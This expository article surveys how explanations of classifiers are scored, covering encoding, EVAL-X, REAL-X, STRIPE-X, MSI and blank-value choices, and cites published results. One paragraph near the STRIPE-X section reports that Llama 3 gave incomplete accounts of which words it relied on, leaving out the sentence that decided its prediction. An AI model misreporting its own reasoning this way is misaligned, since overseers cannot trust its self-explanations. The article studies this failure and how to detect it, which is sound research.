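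Zheng and colleagues also suggest hiding random parts of the input before choosing a test, to see how quickly the black box loses accuracy. If accuracy falls slowly, there is less reason to fine-tune a copy. Vandenhirtz and Vogt apply similar reasoning to classifiers trained on masked images from the start, and find that these don't need retraining. The current advice therefore depends on the model, whereas ROAR prescribed retraining in general.

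#### What the fine-tuned copy can't tell us

Fine-tuning solves one problem but creates another. In the toy case, a copy fine-tuned on inputs that often lack the first chunk will learn to use the second as well. It then scores 100% on either chunk alone. The original black box would have failed without the first chunk, and that failure was the only evidence of which chunk it used.

Fine-tuning on the true labels in step 2 moves the copy further from the original. The original LSTM called the *Bugsy* review positive, but the fine-tuned copy might call it negative. A user who wants to explain the LSTM could instead fine-tune the copy on the LSTM's outputs, as VIBI does with its approximator. The targets would then include the LSTM's mistakes, but the copy could still learn to use other chunks.

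A high score from a network trained on random masks thus means that the chunks are informative to a model used to missing input. A low score is stronger evidence against the rationale than a low score from a black box that was not trained on masked inputs, provided that the network's training masks were as severe as those in the test. However, random masking rarely produces any particular combination of chunks, so the network may predict less accurately from a given rationale than a network trained only on that combination.

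F-Fidelity can also help choose k. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the removal score rises with s until the selection includes all of the most influential elements. The score falls once the limit β takes effect, because the same number of removals is spread over more and more unimportant elements. The turning point therefore indicates how long the explanation should be, a choice VIBI leaves to the user.

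### Plausible values instead of zeros

All the tests so far leave visible gaps in the input. One could instead fill the gaps with values that might plausibly have been there, so that the black box gets a complete input of a familiar kind. Repeating this with different fillings and averaging the outputs gives

$$P(y\mid x_S)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(y\mid x_S,\tilde x^{(m)}\big)$$

where $x_S$ is the rationale and each $\tilde x^{(m)}$ is one filling for everything else. If the fillings follow the true distribution of inputs that contain the rationale, this average approaches the probability that L2X's approximator has to guess. For the *Bugsy* review, it would mean writing many reviews around "enjoyable", "exciting" and the other three words, and counting how often the LSTM calls them positive.

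*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) studies this idea, known as multiple imputation, in a framework called LEX. It shows that L2X and several related methods are special cases of LEX that fill every gap with zero. On artificial data, filling the gaps with a constant outside the range from −1 to 1 made both the selected features and the predictions much worse.

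Two of the test datasets have a known region that must contain the relevant information. In the first, Switching Panels, each image shows a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing side by side, in random order. In one version the label is the digit, so every selected pixel in the clothing panel counts as an error. (A second version uses the clothing as the label.) When the explainer may select about 10% of the pixels, filling in the other pixels with samples from a generative model leads to fewer errors than filling them with zeros, with similar accuracy. It also leads to fewer errors than training the predictor beforehand on images randomly masked with zeros.

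The second dataset consists of face photos from CelebA, and the task is to tell whether the person is smiling. The relevant region is a box around the mouth. Plausible and constant fillings perform about equally well on these photos, so the advantage seen on the digits doesn't hold for every kind of image. On both datasets, Senetaire and colleagues trained the explainer and predictor together on the true labels. The results therefore show which kind of filling helps an explainer find the right region, and only indirectly which is best for scoring explanations of a black box that has already been trained.

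Hase and colleagues got a much worse result for text. One of their five removal methods fills the gaps with words proposed by a language model such as BERT and averages the classifier's predictions over the different fillings. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. With perfect fillings and a well-calibrated classifier, averaging should do at least as well as any other method. The fillings were probably too poor for this, since up to 80% of the words were missing. A language model that has to guess the main adjective of a review can easily reverse the review's sentiment.

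Even when a generator fills in the masked input perfectly, the score doesn't show which part the black box used. In the toy case, the two bits are always equal, so a generator given the second bit can fill in the first correctly. A rationale containing only the second bit then scores 100%, although the black box reads only the first. If the first bit is instead copied from a randomly chosen input, it is right half the time and the score is 50%. The lower score shows that the black box uses something outside the rationale, but half of the resulting inputs have unequal bits, which never occurs in the data.

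## Testing whether the choice of chunks gives away the answer

In the toy case with two equal bits, the black box didn't use the selected chunk, but the chunk's content matched the output. An explanation can also score 100% when the content of its chunks is unrelated to the output. Suppose the input is three independent fair bits and the black box returns the first. The explainer, which may select one bit, selects bit 2 when the output is 0 and bit 3 when the output is 1. Neither bit depends on the output, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the output from which bit was selected. Conveying the answer through the choice of chunks rather than their content is called encoding.

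| Evaluating model | Hidden bits have their own symbol | Hidden bits become 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator trained with the explainer | 100% | 75% |
| New network trained on this explainer's hard masks | 100% | 75% |
| Network trained on random masks | 50% | 50% |

If hidden bits have their own symbol, such as a question mark, the approximator always receives the position of the selected bit. If hidden bits are set to 0 instead, a selected 0 looks the same as a hidden bit. On half of the inputs, the approximator receives three zeros and has to guess, which gives it 25 points. On the other half, it receives a single 1, whose position reveals the output, which adds 50 points. VIBI also uses zeros, but no real word is likely to have an embedding of zeros, so for text the zeros work like a separate symbol.

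A network trained on random masks to predict the black box's output learns that bits 2 and 3 carry no information about that output, so it can only guess.

The middle row shows a limit of retraining on hard masks: the new network learns any code just as the approximator did.

### A digit from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found encoding in L2X. They trained it on MNIST to select one pixel out of 784, and its approximator then classified 96.0% of images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The targets were the true labels instead of a black box's outputs, but the argument is the same. One pixel can't contain enough information to tell ten digits apart, so the explainer must have classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

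They also prove that some training objectives favor encoding the label in the choice of features. Their lemma covers methods that train the explainer and approximator together and add a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input, because each class can be assigned its own feature. For example, identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, and the choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry 9.6 bits. A second lemma extends the result to uncertain labels, where each selection can stand for a different list of class probabilities.

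VIBI has far more possible selections than it needs to encode the output. Choosing four patches out of 49 can carry 17.7 bits, and choosing five words out of 750 can carry about 41. But VIBI and L2X fix the number of chunks, k, and have no penalty per chunk, so the lemma doesn't imply that they must encode the output in their selections. If the contents of four patches determine the output, a selection that doesn't use a code predicts it as well as one that does, but a code predicts better when the contents of k chunks aren't enough.

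For text, the code can depend on which tokens the explainer picks, regardless of their position. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an explainer that picks a period when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. A code like this may be why VIBI picked so many stopwords and punctuation marks in the AIM comparison, but a poorly trained explainer could produce the same result. VIBI's own approximator would help to tell the two apart, because it should do well on those tokens if they form a code.

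### Features that decide which others matter

Jethani and colleagues describe a less obvious kind of encoding, in which the selected features are relevant but one important feature is missing. Their example is predicting the risk of death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other feature matters. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

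An explainer can use the troponin value to choose between the two images and then show only the chosen image, so a reader of the explanation wouldn't learn that troponin mattered. The approximator can infer from this choice whether troponin was abnormal, so including the value would add nothing to its prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that with a penalty on the number of features, the preferred solution leaves out control flow features like troponin, provided that each branch uses a different set of other features.

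### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Their test for encoding, EVAL-X, uses a separate network that trains on random masks:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid m(x,r))\big],\qquad r_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

Here m(x, r) is the input with a special value replacing each feature for which r is 0. A fair coin toss, independent of the input, decides whether each feature is kept, so the mask contains no information about the label. The best possible network therefore returns the true probability of the label given the visible values, for every subset of features. If an explanation scores well with its own approximator but badly with this network, it may be encoding the label in its choice of features.

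REAL-X is an explanation method based on the same idea. Its approximator trains only on random masks, so it can't learn to infer the answer from which features the explainer selects. The explainer learns to select a small set of features from which this approximator predicts well. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which optimizes its explainer the same way but trains the approximator on the explainer's selections. They also tested INVASE, an earlier method that trains the two jointly.

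Each input in the artificial datasets S1 to S3 consists of 11 random numbers. In S1, the sign of the eleventh number decides whether the label depends on numbers 1 and 2 or on numbers 3 to 6. S2 and S3 work similarly.

| Measure (%) | Data | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow feature selected | S1 | 100 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 |
| | S2 | 100 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 |
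| | S3 | 100 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| Accuracy, own approximator | S1 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Accuracy, EVAL-X | S1 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Accuracy, own approximator | MNIST | 93.8 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Accuracy, EVAL-X | MNIST | 86.7 | 11.4 | 50.3 | 56.9 |

REAL-X always selects the control flow feature, which the jointly trained methods usually omit. But REAL-X also selects more irrelevant features, which make up 10.7% of its selections on S1, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X.

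But EVAL-X's accuracy barely reflects the omission. On S1, L2X leaves out the control flow feature three times out of four, yet its accuracy is within 0.2 points of REAL-X's. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the network's scores rank positive cases above negative ones, differs more clearly, at 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.742 for L2X.

On MNIST, L2X's accuracy drops from 96.0% to 11.4% when EVAL-X does the scoring. The 96.0% is enough to conclude that the pixel's position gave away the answer. The 11.4% is harder to interpret. EVAL-X's random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and practically never fewer than 300, so an image with one visible pixel is off-distribution for EVAL-X too. About 11.4% of MNIST's test digits are 1s, so EVAL-X may have output "1" almost every time.

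INVASE's result raises the same doubt. Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE selects much the same pixels for every digit. A selection that hardly varies can't encode much about which digit is shown, so EVAL-X's trouble with sparse masks may account for part of the 43-point drop. BASE-X seems more likely to be encoding the digit, since it marks some 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none.

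The rationales also differ in length. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest pixels at which the method's own approximator stayed within 5% of the full-image network. This rule selects settings where the incentive to encode is strongest, and it leaves L2X with a single pixel. The experiment shows that joint training can lead to encoding, but not how often this happens at the lengths people normally use.

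*Have We Learned to Explain?* tests EVAL-X on the artificial data, whose 11 features have only 2,048 subsets, by training a separate network for each subset. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower than those networks' scores, by at most 0.027 in area under the curve. REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations, but L2X and INVASE swapped places on S1. VIBI divides each digit image into 49 patches. If a fair coin flip decided whether to show each patch, fewer than one in a billion masks would show four or fewer patches, so an evaluator for VIBI would have to train on much sparser masks than EVAL-X does.

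The last experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart. The approximators of L2X and BASE-X were right on 75.0% and 74.3% of test images. EVAL-X's accuracy was 54.0% on L2X's selections, 51.7% on BASE-X's, and 52.3% on INVASE's. With 300 test images, none of these three accuracies is clearly better than guessing. REAL-X did better than all three methods.

Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). The comparison with BASE-X is the most informative because it shares REAL-X's optimization, so the gap between them probably comes from the random masks. But the ranks reflect what a radiologist would need to see, and a network may have relied on something else.

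### Does VIBI's penalty prevent encoding?

VIBI's extra term is a candidate for preventing codes, because it penalizes selections that vary with the input and a code has to vary with the output. How much a code would cost follows from a chain of inequalities that holds for any prior r(z):

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\;\ge\; I(x,z)\;\ge\; I(y,z)$$

If the mask z always identifies the correct class among ten equally common ones, I(y,z) is log 10, or 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the penalty is then at least 0.23. The approximator's average log score can rise from −2.30, the score for giving every class 10%, to 0, a gain of ten times the minimum penalty.

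With two equally common labels, the figures are 0.07 and 0.69, and the ratio is the same. In this idealized calculation, the penalty outweighs the benefit of a code only if β is above 1. Bang and colleagues used values far below that, 0.1 and 0.01, for their main results.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The approximator reads the code perfectly. With relaxed masks, the noise would cause some errors, so the real gain is smaller.
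- The minimum penalty requires a suitable prior. A uniform prior over 49 patches comes very close if the explainer gives each digit its own group of about five patches and picks among them at random. If each digit has just one patch, the divergence is log 49 and the penalty is 0.39.
- The divergence covers the whole mask. With k = 4, a penalty on only one of the four draws could be as low as 0.06. Counting all four draws for the groups of five would make it 0.92.

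All of these penalties are still well below 2.30. To find the exact penalty, one has to check the code for r(z) and the number of draws the divergence covers.

An honest explainer, which doesn't use a code, also usually does better than a guess made with no information. Suppose it gets an average log score of −0.3, and its choice of patches depends on the shape and position of each digit, with a divergence of 3 nats. At β = 0.1, its total is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, while the code's total is 0 − 0.23 = −0.23. The penalty favors the code here because naming the class requires less variation in the choice of patches than adapting to each image.

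A large β doesn't solve the problem either, because the penalty applies to the selection probabilities and the hard mask depends only on their order. If an explainer makes four patches 10% more likely than the other 45, the divergence from a uniform prior is 0.0004. Even at β = 100 the penalty is only 0.04, but the hard mask reveals exactly which four patches they are. The relaxed masks would barely reflect such a small difference, so VIBI's approximator would probably not learn to use it, but a new network trained on the hard masks could.

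None of this shows that VIBI's published explanations encode the answer in their choice of chunks. VIBI's rationale fidelity with four patches is 77.5%, which rules out a complete code that the approximator could read from hard masks, but a partial code is still possible.

### An adversary for the hidden chunks

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, call encoding a combinatorial shortcut and name L2X and VIBI as methods that may suffer from it. To counter it, they add a second approximator, which is trained to predict the black box's output from the unselected features. Training alternates between updating both approximators to predict the output and updating the explainer so that the output is easier to predict from the selected features and harder to predict from the rest. The explainer also receives the black box's output as an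 input, which makes encoding easier because the explainer no longer has to predict the class itself.

The test used film reviews with ten selected words and a convolutional network as the black box. The new networks were trained on the hard-masked reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which a model's prediction matches the black box's original label.

| Method | Black box, selected words | New network, selected words | Black box, other words | New network, other words |
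|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.5 | 98.7 | 59.1 | 81.8 |
| Without adversary | 78.3 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Without black-box output as input | 92.5 | 92.0 | 54.3 | 79.8 |
| VIBI | 90.8 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| L2X | 89.2 | 89.1 | 82.9 | 83.8 |

The row without the adversary shows the pattern expected from encoding. A new network recovers the label from the ten words 99.3% of the time, but the black box does so only 78.3% of the time. The black box also gives the same label on 97.6% of reviews when those words are missing, so it hardly depended on them. With the adversary, the gap between the two models disappears, and the black box changes its label much more often when the words are missing.

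VIBI and L2X don't have this gap. If their ten words contained a strong code, the new network should have done better than the black box, so this is some evidence that VIBI did not encode the answer in its choice of words on these reviews. However, Liang and colleagues' result for VIBI is hard to reconcile with the AIM comparison. They found that its words reproduced the black box's label 90.8% of the time, while the same kind of test in the AIM comparison gave 56.8% for ten words and a GRU. The black boxes differ, and the settings may too, but a difference of 34 points suggests that results for VIBI depend heavily on who trains it.

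On clothing images, the new network scores 7.8 points higher than the black box for VIBI and 12.6 points higher for L2X. This could be because the choice of chunks encodes the answer, or because the black box has difficulty with images that are mostly blank. A network trained on random masks would help to separate these two explanations.

The theoretical guarantee for the adversary is weak. Liang and colleagues show that if the hidden part of the input were independent of the output, the mask would also be independent of the output, and they conclude that training encourages this independence. But in their experiment, a new network still predicts the output from the hidden words in 81.8% of reviews, so training left the hidden words far from independent of the output.

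Requiring independence would also rule out some legitimate explanations. A patch on the top bar is a sensible choice for a 7 but not for a 1, so a good mask for digits will often depend on the digit.

### Passing the tests without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues set out to get high scores without improving any explanation. Their first targets were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which compare the black box's confidence on the full text with its confidence when the rationale is missing or stands alone. Texts of both kinds are easy to tell from ordinary ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to do this and combined it with the original model:

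1. If the input looks like an ordinary text, return the original model's output.
2. If it looks like a rationale for some label, return that label with 100% confidence.
3. If it looks like a text whose rationale for some label is missing, give that label a confidence of zero.

The table shows comprehensiveness before and after this change. Each rationale is the top 10% of the words. Movies contains film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions.

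| Explanation | Movies, before | Movies, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words now score higher than LIME did before. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on Movies, where the original model was already confident about most rationales, and by 0.20 on BoolQ. The model's F1-score on ordinary texts didn't change on these two datasets but fell by up to 1.5 points on two others, presumably because the detector mistook some ordinary texts for masked ones.

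An ordinary black box contains no such detector, so existing scores are not necessarily inflated. But these measures depend entirely on how a model behaves on inputs its users never send, so a developer can raise the score by changing that behavior without changing the explanations.

The second target was EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues looked up the predicted label and then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, compared with the other label. Apart from the label, the procedure uses nothing from the model it supposedly explains. The model was right on 92.5% of reviews. EVAL-X's accuracy on the selected words was:

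| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

They treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign that EVAL-X has detected encoding, so the explanations pass from ten words on. The pass at ten words is narrow, because the standard deviation over five evaluators is 5.4 points and the drop may well have exceeded the threshold for some of them. At 50 words the explanations pass clearly.

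Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by trying words until one makes it output the desired label. One word per review is then enough for EVAL-X to match the model's own accuracy. To test the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator and chose the words by a vote among them. By their criterion, these explanations passed at 50 words or more.

Unlike the punctuation in the period-and-comma code, the words selected here really are evidence for the label. The explanation is deceptive because of what it leaves out. The *Bugsy* review contains both praise and criticism, so the procedure would pick words of praise if given the output "positive" and words of criticism if given "negative". EVAL-X would probably accept both selections, because it tests whether typical reviews with these words have this label. It doesn't test whether the review contained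 equally strong words for the opposite label, or whether the black box used any of the selected words.

### A definition of encoding

The examples so far include positions that act as a code, missing control flow features, and one-sided evidence. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover all three with one condition. Let v be the set of features that the explainer selects, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 when the explainer selects exactly v. An explanation encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

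$$P(y\mid x_v,\,E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v)$$

For a post-hoc explanation, y is the black box's output. The right side is the probability of y given the values alone. The left side is the probability of y given both the values and the fact that the explainer chose to show them. If the two are equal, a reader can interpret the values without considering why the explainer chose them.

The two differ only if the shown values do not determine whether the explainer would select v and the selection adds information about the output. An explainer that always shows the same features therefore never encodes, even if those features are useless.

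Another example, with three fair bits A, B and C, shows how existing tests perform by this standard. If C is 1, the output equals A with probability 0.9, and if C is 0, it equals B with probability 0.9. The explainer shows A when C is 1 and B when C is 0, but it never shows C. Given only the value of A, the output matches it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Also knowing that the explainer chose to show A raises the probability to 0.9, so the explanation encodes.

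ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score because the remaining two bits carry no information about the output once the relevant one is removed. The adversary of Liang and colleagues wouldn't detect the problem either, for the same reason.

EVAL-X does better, but only if the score takes confidence into account. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible average log score under EVAL-X can't be encoding. Here the average log score is −0.44, and it would be −0.33 with all three bits. This gap doesn't appear in accuracy, because EVAL-X predicts that the output equals the visible bit and is right 90% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy even with all three bits. This may be why EVAL-X's accuracy on S1 barely distinguished L2X from REAL-X.

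The proof also doesn't help when the explanation has to be short. Always showing A avoids encoding but has an average log score of −0.61, worse than the encoding explanation's −0.44. An explainer that is optimized for EVAL-X score and may show only one bit will therefore encode. Puli and colleagues observed this when they limited REAL-X to one feature on artificial data, where it hid the control flow feature on at least 80% of inputs. VIBI always works under such a limit, so training its approximator on random masks would remove arbitrary codes but not necessarily this kind of encoding.

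### STRIPE-X

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x_v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v)\big]$$

The penalty measures how much the choice of features reveals about the output beyond their values, and it is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode. In the example with A, B and C, the penalty is 0.10 nats. With α = 20, the value used in the paper, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to −2.48, while the score for always showing A stays at −0.61.

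An explanation without encoding can't score below −H(y), which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding, unless estimation error caused it.

Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches, two of them colored and two of them photos of cats or dogs. The label depends on one of the photos, and the color determines which one. Higher is better for all three scores.

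| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the photo that counts | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photo | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position as a code | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the output | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photo that counts, without the color | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both honest explanations above all three encoding ones. When limited to one patch, REAL-X produced the explanation in the last row on every image.

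They also tested explanations that the language model Llama 3 gave for its own predictions. Each text described a day and a film with one adjective each, then either ended or told the reader to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to predict the sentiment about the film and list all the words it had relied on. On more than 70% of the texts, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69.

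The guarantee has a gap because the required α depends on how strongly an explanation encodes. With two equally common labels and α = 20, an explanation that encodes less than about 0.035 nats could score above the threshold.

Estimation is a bigger obstacle for VIBI. The penalty requires a classifier that predicts, from the visible values, whether the explainer would select exactly these features. This is feasible with four patches, and Puli and colleagues used only the five most common selections for Llama 3. VIBI can choose among so many sets of patches or words that most selections would occur once or never in the test data. One could group similar selections, such as those covering the same region of an image, but the test would then miss any code that uses differences within a group.

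## Setting the test and diagnosing the result

A score depends on both the evaluating model and how the test is set up. Whoever runs the test decides how large the chunks are, how many to select, what to put in place of the hidden ones, how to compare outputs, and whether to keep the rationale or remove it.

### Keeping the rationale or removing it

Suppose a review contains two words of praise, "superb" and "moving". One black box gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of these words is present and 0.05 if neither is. Another gives 0.95 only if both are present.

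| Black box | Rationale | "Positive", rationale alone | "Positive", rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word is enough | "superb" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One word is enough | both words | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Needs both words | "superb" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Needs both words | both words | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the black box needs only "superb" or "moving", keeping just "superb" reproduces the output exactly, so sufficiency is perfect. Removing "superb" changes nothing because "moving" is still there, so comprehensiveness is zero. Both results are correct, since "superb" is sufficient for the output but not necessary. When the black box needs both words, "superb" is necessary but not sufficient, so it scores poorly on sufficiency and well on comprehensiveness.

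With k = 1, no choice of word can pass the removal test on the first black box. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) nevertheless requires an ideal rationale to pass both tests. The rationale must predict the output as well as the full input does, and the rest of the input must leave clearly more uncertainty about the output. By this standard, "superb" alone is a poor rationale. It is still a correct answer for someone who wants one good reason for the output, but someone who wants to know which words would have to be removed to change the output needs both words.

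Only a score's formula reliably shows which test it belongs to, because papers use the same names for different tests. Madabushi and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the black box's probability on the kept part and "fidelity" for the fall in probability after removal. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a removal score, "fidelity at k", which is the average fall in probability after masking the five highest-ranked words. In VIBI, approximator fidelity and rationale fidelity are both keep tests.

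### Chunk size and k

A rationale can't be more precise than its chunks. If a chunk is a sentence and one word in it decides the output, the rationale includes the whole sentence, and a keep test doesn't penalize the extra words.

Smaller chunks are more precise but leave more room for encoding. Four 4×4 patches and sixteen 2×2 patches both show 64 pixels of a digit, but the choice of four patches out of 49 can carry 17.7 bits, while the choice of sixteen out of 196 can carry about 77. Scores for different chunk sizes are therefore not strictly comparable even when the visible area is the same, and certainly not when only k is the same.

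Increasing k also makes both tests easier. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that a rationale can contain many irrelevant words and still score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as the entire text would. The paper proposes dropping words from the rationale at random and recording how fast each score worsens. If sufficiency worsens slowly, the rationale contains irrelevant or redundant words. If it worsens quickly, the dropped words were needed, and comprehensiveness helps to show why.

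The two black boxes above behave this way when we drop one word from a rationale that contains both. When one word is enough, sufficiency stays at zero, its best value here, but comprehensiveness falls from 0.90 to zero. When the black box needs both, sufficiency worsens from zero to 0.90 and comprehensiveness stays at 0.90. If the rationale also contains "the", dropping that word changes neither score, so the two curves together can distinguish padding from redundancy.

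#### A penalty for large masks

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, include the size of the explanation in the score itself. Their metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), starts from a heatmap with values between 0 and 1 and selects all pixels above a threshold. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{MSI}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{\text{kept}}-S_{\text{rest}})+(A_{\text{show}}-A_{\text{hide}})\big]-m$$

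$S_{\text{kept}}$ is the model's accuracy with only the selected pixels visible, and $S_{\text{rest}}$ is its accuracy with only the unselected pixels visible. $A_{\text{show}}$ is the average accuracy as the threshold rises to 1 and leaves fewer pixels visible. $A_{\text{hide}}$ is the average accuracy as the selected pixels disappear in order of importance, with the unselected pixels already gone. The last term, m, is the selected share of the image.

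In a comparison of two masks for the same image of a digit, the model predicts correctly from either one, but the larger mask covers most of the image.

| Measure | Better if | Smaller mask | Larger mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, by heatmap value | high | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Deletion, by heatmap value | low | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Insertion, by share of pixels | high | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Deletion, by share of pixels | low | 0.164 | 0.164 |
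| Change after insertion, by heatmap value | low | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Change after deletion, by heatmap value | high | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Change after insertion, by share of pixels | low | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Change after deletion, by share of pixels | high | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MSI without the size penalty | high | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Size penalty m | low | 0.247 | 0.887 |
| MSI | high | 0.617 | −0.019 |

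Insertion restores pixels to a blank image, most important first, and deletion removes them from the full image in the same order. The two heatmaps have identical scores on all four measures by share of pixels, probably because they rank the pixels in the same order. These measures test only the order, so they can't show that one heatmap marks far too much of the image as important. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference in MSI.

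Methods such as VIBI always select k chunks, so they all receive the same penalty at a given k (4/49, or about 0.08, for four patches). The penalty can't change how explainers rank at that k, but it can change rankings when explanations have different lengths. Its weight is arbitrary. Selecting another tenth of the image lowers the score as much as losing ten points of the averaged accuracy term.

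Singh and colleagues warn that a score near zero can mean either that the mask is too large or that the image contains other valid evidence outside it. In the review with two words of evidence, both problems lower the score, but only the oversized mask brings it to zero. Suppose the review has 100 words and the correct label is "positive". If the mask gives "superb" a value of 1 and all other words 0, the accuracy terms come to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.01, so MSI is 0.49. Selecting both evidence words gives 0.98. Selecting the whole review gives 1 for the accuracy terms and 1 for the penalty, so MSI is zero. Reporting the accuracy terms and the penalty separately would show whether size or redundancy lowered the total.

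MSI's separate parts also matter for judging LAX, the explanation method that Singh and colleagues designed to maximize MSI. On CIFAR-10 photos, LAX has an MSI of 0.007 and Grad-CAM −0.225. Without the penalty, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead, 0.374 to 0.345, so LAX's lead comes entirely from its smaller masks. Singh and colleagues also recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI for a model and dataset. Anyone who does this should choose it on separate data. MSI measures accuracy by default, so a post-hoc test should instead measure agreement with the black box's original output.

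### The value in hidden chunks

In a linear model, hiding a chunk changes the score by the chunk's weight times the difference between its original value and the blank value. For example, suppose two pixels have weights 2 and 1 and brightness 0.1 and 0.9. Painting the first pixel black (0) lowers the score by 0.2, and painting the second black lowers it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. If the blank value is white (1) instead, hiding the first raises the score by 1.8 and hiding the second raises it by only 0.1, so the first seems more important.

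In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the blank value can determine which method gets the best deletion score, even for linear models. The best methods include Integrated Gradients and occlusion when hidden pixels are set to zero, but are saliency maps and SmoothGrad when uniform noise is added to the pixels instead. The deletion ranking also varied widely with the blank value in an experiment with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photos.

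The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this is only limited reassurance, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far off-distribution. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images that weren't. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mostly measures how quickly a method gets the image out of the off-distribution range. A keep test with small k also uses off-distribution inputs, since almost the whole input is blank.

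They also found that the network confidently predicted a class for most kinds of blank image. Any test with a black box should include a check of its predictions on blank inputs, which is easy to do. If an LSTM gives an empty review a 90% probability of "positive", five irrelevant words could reproduce every positive output.

None of the blank values they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the training distribution. Their alternative, an artificial image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero, does better on this trade-off. Creating it requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query the network can't use it.

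Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how a bad blank value can hide real differences. They removed patches from breast MRI scans in order of importance and averaged the classifier's confidence over the removals, with a lower average being better. Attention masking excludes patches from the transformer's computation instead of filling them with a blank value.

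| Order of removal | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

No method is clearly better than random removal with black patches, but Grad-CAM beats random removal by 0.176 with attention masking. The classifier and the heatmaps are the same in both columns, so the change can only come from how the patches are blanked out.

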